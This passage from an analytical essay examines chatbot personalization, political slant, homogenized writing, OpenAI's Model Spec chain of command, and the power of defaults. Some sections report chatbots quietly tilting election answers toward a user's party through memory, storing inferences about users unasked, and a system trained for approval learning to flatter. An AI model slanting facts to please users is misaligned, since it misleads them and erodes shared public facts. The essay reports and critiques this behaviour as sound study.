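In the second row, the users get different answers, each leaning toward their own side, and their opinions still move closer together. Under this formula, opinions converge whenever the answers are closer together than the users' opinions are. An answer gap as small as the one in the Princeton audits would therefore be compatible with Burn-Murdoch's result. But the users in the first row converge more. Burn-Murdoch's finding is about the effect of chatbots compared with no chatbot, so it doesn't show that personalized chatbots are as good for common ground as a single shared one. The formula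 also assumes that everyone gives the same weight to welcome and unwelcome answers, and people often don't.

There is better evidence that common models make people's writing more alike. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use a chatbot as they liked. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who had the chatbot write much of the text than among those who wrote alone. These heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with the result.

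Of the 55 people with a chatbot, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and they wrote much like the people without one. Participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have cared less about the question in the first place, which would also produce more neutral essays.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using an expert's comments. The students had revised the same essays using the same comments, making small changes that went in many directions. The models made larger changes that moved the essays the same way, generally toward supporting self-driving cars, sometimes even when told only to correct the grammar.

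Earlier research found similar effects. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. It also reports that Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that AI kept the core content while making the texts more uniform. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cautions that most such studies compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. It adds that none has examined how different ways of instructing the model change the result, so nobody knows whether personal settings would restore some of the variety.

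People can share information without writing alike, and some uniformity in writing is a loss. A town deciding about a school needs common facts, but it also needs people to argue from them for different conclusions. If every voter's letter to the newspaper takes the same cautious middle position, the town council learns little about what people want. Personal settings could help, as long as they preserve a writer's own position rather than substituting her party's.

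The two bodies of evidence are consistent if each answer has a common part and a personal part, like the scores in a personalized reward model. A model's own tendencies push everyone's text in the same direction, which can make users more alike. Memory adds a smaller push toward each user's side, which can make them less alike. The balance between these effects could change as companies personalize more.

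### From different answers to a worse debate

People who worry about personalized politics often conflate three claims: that users get different answers, that this moves their beliefs apart, and that public debate suffers as a result. The audits and laboratory tests support the first claim, though the effects were small in ordinary use of one product. Soares et al. and Macmillan-Scott et al. both acknowledge that they did not measure any effect on people.

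Evidence for the second claim is thin. In 2024, researchers led by Johns Hopkins University had 272 people write down their thoughts on a subject such as health care or student loans, research it with either a chatbot or a search engine, and write about it again. Eurasia Review's *Chatbots Tell People What They Want To Hear* reported that the chatbot users became more invested in their original ideas and reacted more strongly to articles that challenged them. A chatbot the researchers designed to agree with people strengthened the effect.

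The lead author, Ziang Xiao, traced the effect partly to how people phrased their queries. They typed keywords into the search engine but asked the chatbot full questions. When they asked what the benefits of universal health care are, for example, the answer covered only benefits. This is the wording effect from POLI-SHIFT, seen in actual people. The systems are now two years old, and because the researchers measured opinions right after a single session, the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

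Other findings suggest that chatbots can change minds in either direction. Soares and colleagues cite experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which chatbots that argued for a candidate changed voting intentions more than traditional campaign advertisements do, as well as research in which large, balanced sets of facts made people's views more moderate. Zakary Tormala of Stanford found that people were more willing to consider an opposing argument when they believed an AI had written it, according to a Deutsche Welle report relayed by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. That willingness would also make a slanted answer more persuasive.

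A long trial could test the second claim directly. Researchers would randomly assign consenting users to have memory on or off for political questions, and follow them for a year that included an election. They would then compare the gap between Democrats and Republicans in each group, both in their opinions and in their beliefs about checkable facts, such as whether prices had risen. The effect would probably be small, so the trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting that memory had widened the gap by 0.05 standard deviations, researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group, half from each party. Measuring everyone's opinions at the start as well would reduce that to about 9,000 per group, if those opinions correlated at 0.8 with the later ones. Few organizations other than the chatbot companies could run such a trial.

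That design would still not test the third claim, because it mixes personalized users with everyone else. In the town with the school, tailoring one voter's answers affected 2% of the pairs, and the damage appeared only when the chatbot tailored everyone's. Researchers would have to assign whole towns to one setting or the other. They could then bring together residents who disagree about a local question and record whether they can agree on a list of relevant facts, and whether each can state the other side's reasons to the other side's satisfaction.

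Assigning whole towns requires more participants than assigning individuals, because neighbors resemble one another. With 100 towns of 100 participants each, and a correlation of 0.02 between people in the same town, 10,000 people would provide about as much information as 3,400 assigned individually. Residents would also keep reading national news and talking to people elsewhere. Until someone runs a trial like this, the third claim rests on Sunstein's reasoning, which is plausible but untested in experiments with chatbots.

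The closest thing to evidence from a real institution comes from a scientific conference, and it points to a common influence rather than a divided one. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference in 2026. Each paper had one review by a person and one that a detection tool attributed to AI. The AI reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. In effect, the researchers who relied on AI were all applying somewhat different standards from their colleagues without having discussed it.

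### Keeping the facts common

One proposed remedy is to personalize only how an answer is expressed. The chatbot could explain tariffs more simply to one user and more bluntly to another while giving both the same facts. Gârbacea's bounded personalization includes such a rule, and OpenAI applies one to national versions of ChatGPT. Zanoni Dias, a researcher on the UNICAMP study, told Deutsche Welle that adapting how an answer is communicated is different from changing its judgment.

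The Princeton audits suggest that such a rule would miss most of the problem. The sites ChatGPT cited leaned no further left or right with memory on than with memory off, and its tone toward each candidate stayed the same. The researchers conclude, mainly by ruling out other explanations, that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasize. To confirm this, they could list every claim in each answer, check which ones appear only with memory on, and count the words each one gets.

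An answer can emphasize one side without leaving out any facts. Suppose a chatbot gives every user the same six facts about tariffs, three favorable and three unfavorable. For one user, it puts the favorable facts first and gives them 70% of the words. For another, it does the same with the unfavorable facts. Both answers are slanted, even though they satisfy a rule that every user must get the same facts.

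Style settings can also unintentionally change which facts a user sees. If a user asks for short answers, the chatbot may give only three of six relevant facts, and it has to choose which three. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, describes the models' answers in the UNICAMP study as factually correct but missing whatever conflicts with the user's view. The article was written for the news agency of the foundation that funded the study. The study can't show such omissions, because its models chose only from five options, but one would expect them when a short answer has to fit a user's outlook.

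A stricter version of the remedy would also keep the emphasis the same for every user. On contested political questions, everyone would get the same core facts in the same order and at the same length, and the chatbot could personalize only the explanation around them. Parts of this are easy. A chatbot could choose at random which candidate to name first, so that each came first half the time for Democrats and Republicans alike. It could also ignore memory on political questions, which would remove the shifts found in the audits. Differences due to wording would remain unless the chatbot gave the same core facts whether a user asked about "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants".

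Alternatives that leave everything to the user look weaker. Dias recommends asking the chatbot for arguments on both sides. This works for people who think to do it, but they probably need it least. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, few participants followed links to the sources, and a chatbot that always disagreed with people didn't change their opinions.

The stricter remedy has its own problem, since someone has to choose the common core. Anderson Bento Soares, the UNICAMP study's first author, told La Banca that anchoring answers to facts is a sensitive matter on topics where there is no consensus. A common core would also remove only the slant that varies by user. If the judges in the Princeton audits were right that the answers on election news favored the Democrats by almost a point, requiring common facts and common emphasis would give every user that same slant.

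## Defaults and bounds still have to be set for everyone

Someone who opens ChatGPT for the first time and asks about tariffs hasn't chosen any settings, so OpenAI has decided the answer's length, tone and order of facts. However many settings it adds, the company also has to decide which ones to offer, what no setting may change, and whose preference prevails when a user disagrees with the business whose app they are using.

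### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI makes these decisions in the Model Spec, its published rules for its models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the rules form what the company calls a chain of command. Instructions can come from OpenAI, a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models, or the person using the product. Each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. The bank and tariff examples in this table are hypothetical.

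| Level | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb | Only OpenAI |
| A business's instruction | A bank's chatbot discusses only banking | The business |
| A user's instruction | A request to be roasted | The user |
| Default on truth and objectivity | A balanced answer about tariffs | A business or user, by explicit instruction |
| Default on style | A friendly tone | A business or user, explicitly or through context |

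The hard rules are the bounds. Most of them forbid actions such as contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, or breaking the law. Extra hard rules apply to users under 18. OpenAI says it adds hard rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it considers them necessary. Everything below the hard rules can change. For example, ChatGPT should not abuse people by default, but it should generally write a roast if a user asks for one.

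OpenAI lets a model pick up a user's taste in style from the way he writes, but the model isn't supposed to guess what he would like to be true. If he wants a different stance on the facts, he has to ask for it, so that he knows about the change. OpenAI says these factual defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". This is a good rule, but ChatGPT doesn't seem to follow it fully, since Princeton CITP found that memory moved election answers slightly toward the user's party without anyone asking.

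OpenAI has also said that personalization can't override ChatGPT's objective point of view. The two statements are compatible if a direct request, such as one for an essay in favor of tariffs, can change the point of view but stored memories and style settings can't.

Even a default of simply helping favors one side on some questions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first requiring the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to follow only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. That is a strong reason for restraint, but someone who thinks it wrong to help sell cigarettes will not see writing the plan as neutral.

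Businesses can steer a model's point of view too. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't cover what other companies build. A church could make a study assistant that answers from its doctrine, and a user who wanted a secular answer might have to go elsewhere. That is reasonable if she chose to download the app, but less so if her school required it.

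Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can criticize specific parts of the published text, but they have no vote on it. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, often up to three months ahead of how they actually behave, and it leaves out much of the product around the model, including how memory works.

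### What is on the menu

Users can choose only among the settings that exist. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. Some had grown attached to its flattering manner, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, explaining in *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models let people adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

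If that percentage refers to all of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users, it is about 800,000 people. By Waldfogel's reasoning, a setting with that many users should survive. But GPT-4o was a whole model, which costs more to keep running than a setting does, and OpenAI had been criticized for the model's flattery. A user who liked GPT-4o can't recreate it by writing "be warm" in a newer model's instructions.

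Companies make some choices themselves and don't offer them to users. In *AI Election Policy*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) compared how companies planned to handle questions about the US midterms. OpenAI worked with Democracy Works on voting procedures and took live vote counts from the Associated Press. Anthropic planned a banner that sent Claude's users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service, and trained Claude not to volunteer political opinions. Company policies like these can matter more than anything stored about a user. For example, the change in ChatGPT's sources that Princeton CITP found after the vote affected everyone in the audit.

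### When one buyer chooses for many users

An employer that buys a chatbot can also decide how it behaves for the whole staff. For example, a US executive order of July 2025 called for ideological neutrality in the AI models that federal agencies buy. An agency employee may have a conservative or progressive chatbot at home, but the requirement applies to the one she uses at work.

There is a good case for requiring federal agencies to use neutral AI. When a federal employee uses AI to draft a letter to a taxpayer, she speaks for the government, and the taxpayer didn't choose her settings. But someone has to define "neutral," and an administration that does so has an interest in the result. Its definition could also affect people outside the government, since a company may find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers than a separate one for federal agencies.

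In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy that would apply beyond government purchases. According to *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)*, an opinion article in The New Republic, companies that steer chatbots toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" might be committing consumer fraud. The New Republic objected that the Trump administration would decide what counts as ideological. A rule that only required disclosure would fit well with personal settings, since a company that openly labels a chatbot's conservative mode has already disclosed its slant. The rule would be hardest to apply to defaults, because a company that believes its default is neutral would not think it had a slant to disclose.

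Companies have an interest in the definition too. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's own test, which uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics to measure five kinds of bias. When OpenAI applied the method to real conversations, it estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. But most requests have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI also wrote the definition, ran the test and reported the result, so outside audits are still needed.

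### How strongly defaults hold

The default matters because people who dislike it don't always change it. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. The studies compared people who would get an option unless they declined it with people who would get it only if they asked. Making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. For yes-or-no decisions, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

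The effect of a default depends on how many people change it. Take the 60 users who want blunt answers (setting A) and the 40 who want caveats (setting B), and let s be the share of people with the wrong default who switch. The total value is 60 + 40s if A is the default and 40 + 60s if B is.

| Share who switch (s) | Total with A as default | Total with B as default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
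| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 60.4 | 40.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| 0.73 | 89.2 | 83.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If nobody switches, the default has the same effect as one rule for everyone. The average effect of 27 points corresponds to s = 0.73. At that value, about 71 out of 100 people would get blunt answers if those were the default, and about 44 would if caveats were. By making caveats the default, the developer could therefore leave most people with them even though 60 out of 100 prefer blunt answers.

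OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many users change ChatGPT's behavior settings, but figures on which model people pick give a rough idea. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Sam Altman's figures on daily use of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. After the launch of GPT-5, the share of users who used one each day rose from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on ChatGPT Plus (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model. Willison concluded that very few people had used the old menu to pick a better model.

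These figures concern models, not tone or politics. They also don't measure s directly, since people who never open a menu may be happy with what they have. In the 60/40 example, if 1% of all users switched away from A, that would be 2.5% of the people who wanted B. If only 2% of users wanted B, that same 1% would be half of them. To measure s, a company would have to ask a sample of users which behavior they prefer and then check how many have it.

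People may keep a default because they take it as a recommendation, want to avoid the effort of switching, or feel that they already own it, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*. They tend to keep defaults less often when their preferences are strong and varied. A committed conservative who finds ChatGPT too progressive may therefore change its instructions or move to Grok. Someone with little interest in politics is more likely to keep the default, and may also have fewer settled opinions to compare it with.

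However, the 58 results that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled varied widely. Forty-six showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two went the other way. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, pointed to this variation in response to researchers who had described default effects as almost a law. Their own experiments suggest one explanation, since defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer. Sign-up is a bad time for a chatbot to ask about settings, because the user wants to get to her question. It could ask again after a week, when she has seen what the default is like.

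### A default that changed opinions

Some defaults influence people without giving them a reason to look for a setting. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this on 1,912 participants sampled to resemble the US population. Each participant read summaries of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The researchers randomly assigned people to read the Wikipedia version or one of three factually accurate versions by GPT-4o. They asked the model to write the default version as a historian and teacher, and gave it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt for the other two.

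Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion afterwards | Effect compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
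| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

The default version moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal one. The shift of 0.1 points is what would result if one reader in ten moved a full point and the others didn't move. In *AI's hidden bias*, a Yale press release on AlphaGalileo, a researcher called the effects "modest" but said they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts. The experiment couldn't test this possibility because participants gave their opinions right after reading.

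The result for the default version is also fairly fragile. Shu and colleagues found that this version had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analyzed each group separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate support for there being no effect. The experiment covered only two events and one model, though GPT-4o also wrote liberal-leaning summaries of many similar events. Wikipedia's editors have their own views, so the comparison shows that the two sources differ but not which is closer to neutral.

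If the effect is real, personal settings would do little about it. A conservative who has told ChatGPT to be balanced about elections may not think of a question about a 1919 strike as political, and he can't ask for a different framing unless he notices the first one. So s is probably close to zero for defaults like this.

### Asking the public about the default

OpenAI has asked members of the public how its models should behave by default. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people may reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, which the participants had not read. On average, participants agreed with the model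 about 80% of the time.

The 80% agreement may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of answers, guessing would produce 50%. The model that ranked the answers was also trained on human preference data, so it may have matched people's views partly because of that training rather than because the Spec matched them. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which are among the subjects people most want to control for themselves.

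To turn these rankings into rules, OpenAI had a reasoning model look for patterns of disagreement and propose new wording, while a researcher did the same by hand. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want ChatGPT to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The model missed this. OpenAI's staff then adopted some of the proposed changes, including clarifications of existing rules. They postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposed changes were what they had meant.

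OpenAI was also less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the chain of command. The public therefore had the most influence over defaults, which users can often change, and the least over the bounds, which they can't. Participants judged single answers without considering wider risks, which is a reason to treat their judgments with caution. Someone might have approved of an erotic story without thinking about how to keep it from children. But the solution is to give people more information before asking about the bounds, as Meta's forum did, rather than to give their answers less weight.

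### "By default" and "if requested"

Ranking answers also doesn't show whether a participant wants a personal setting, a default or a bound. If she ranks a polite answer above one with swearing, she may want no swearing in her own chatbot (a personal setting), no swearing unless the user asks for it (a default), or no swearing by any chatbot ever (a bound).

People do make these distinctions when they can use their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed the instructions that PRISM's participants wrote for an ideal AI. One person wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested". Another thought it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Both want a common default but are willing to let other people depart from it, so neither shows the nosy preference that a ranking might suggest.

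Suppose that, out of 100 people surveyed, 15 want chatbots never to swear, 70 want them to swear only on request, and 15 want them to swear by default. If asked to choose between a polite answer and one with swearing to an ordinary question, 85 would pick the polite one. A developer could take this as overwhelming support for a ban, although 85 people oppose one, including 70 who picked the polite answer. Asking everyone to choose between "never", "only on request" and "by default" would avoid the mistake.

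Some participants wanted rules without exceptions. One wrote that the AI should never refuse to discuss a topic, and another that it should never recommend anything "underhanded, unfair or illegal". These rules conflict when someone asks how to evade a tax. About 11% of participants mentioned limits on what an AI may do or say. Of these, 65% wanted such limits, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. Some in the mixed group wanted to adjust the limits themselves, and many suggested letting users override them after a warning, which would turn a bound into a default.

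Only 12% asked for customization in any form, and 1% opposed personalization. The remaining 87% may not be content with one chatbot for everyone, since the question asked for two to five sentences about principles the AI should always follow, and people wrote what came to mind first. Sorting the answers also took judgment, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately. The study is better evidence that people distinguish defaults from bounds than of how many hold each view.

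### Can a developer do without a default?

A developer could try to avoid the dispute over defaults by making every new user choose before the first conversation. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention required choices as an alternative to defaults. But someone still has to write the questions and decide how many to ask. Some people would say yes to both "Do you want direct answers?" and "Do you want careful answers?", so the result depends on which one is asked. At 15 seconds each, ten questions would take 800 million users about 33 million hours in total. New users also don't yet know how the options differ in practice. Whatever the questions don't cover still needs a default.

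Random assignment would avoid favoring either camp. With a fair coin, an average of 50 of the 100 people in the example would start with the setting they want, compared with 60 if everyone started with blunt answers. If each user gets blunt answers with probability p, the expected number is 40 + 20p, which is highest when everyone gets them. A developer might accept that loss to avoid seeming to recommend one side. It would still have to decide which settings to assign randomly and at what odds. A sensible company would not, for example, randomly turn on romantic conversation for users who might be 12 years old.

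Randomly assigning the starting setting for a small sample of users is more useful. If 1,000 new users start with blunt answers and 1,000 with caveats, the developer can compare how many switch away from each. In the example, 40% of the first group and 60% of the second have a reason to switch. If both camps are equally likely to do so, 50% more people will leave the less popular setting. This measures behavior rather than survey answers, but it misses people who would prefer the other setting and don't switch.

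Even a chatbot that adapts to each user by prediction needs defaults that apply to everyone. ChatGPT's memory, for example, is on unless the user turns it off, as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of 2,050 stored memories from 80 users without the user asking. About half contained psychological insights about the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same in a larger sample, where users had asked for only 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. Yet OpenAI told users on its help page that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembers.

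Memory is itself a default, and most of its content comes from rules that OpenAI wrote for everyone. The company has to decide whether the system may infer things like a user's religion or health. It has to define a successful prediction, since a system optimized for immediate approval of its answers will learn to flatter. It also has to choose a starting point for people the system knows nothing about. The GPT-5 router requires similar decisions. It gives a slower and probably more expensive answer to some people who would never have opened the model menu, but OpenAI decides which questions deserve one.

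The last possibility is to ask the user each time. This works for a few large decisions. A chatbot can reasonably ask whether a wedding speech should be funny, for example, though it shouldn't delay an answer about a newborn's fever to ask about tone. But even an answer about tariffs involves dozens of choices about length, vocabulary, sources and order, and few people would answer a question about each. The developer still has to decide which choices justify an interruption. Asking a user whether she wants a left-wing or right-wing account of tariffs also presents the subject as a contest between two sides, which she may not have had in mind.

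OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. That might fit people better than one default, but the company would have to decide which users start with which default. If it assigns them by country or language, it has made a version for each group, and minorities within those groups start with the wrong one. If it relies on what users say about themselves, it is back to requiring them to choose a default or predicting which one they would want.

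### How much personalization lowers the stakes

All of these methods still leave a decision that applies to everyone, but often a less important one. Suppose people disagree about whether chatbots may swear. If the result is a rule for everyone, the losing side doesn't get what it wants at all. If the result is only a default, users who dislike it and know about the setting lose at most the effort of changing it. With a visible switch, that may take a minute, so people have much less reason to fight over the default than over a ban.

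Personalization reduces the harm of a bad default only if users know there is something to change. Someone who dislikes swearing will notice it in the first answer, but someone who reads a slanted account of a strike may never notice the slant, so the default harms him almost as much as if there were no setting. Public input and outside audits are therefore most valuable for defaults that users can't easily see, such as which facts an answer emphasizes, and least valuable for tone.

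Personalization can also reduce the number of bounds. A company that can offer swearing on request doesn't have to choose between forbidding it and imposing it on everyone. But the remaining bounds, such as those that protect other people, matter as much as before, because no setting helps a user who thinks a limit is wrong or a victim who thinks it is too weak. Under the chain of command, OpenAI's rules take precedence in such cases, and OpenAI's staff approve those rules.
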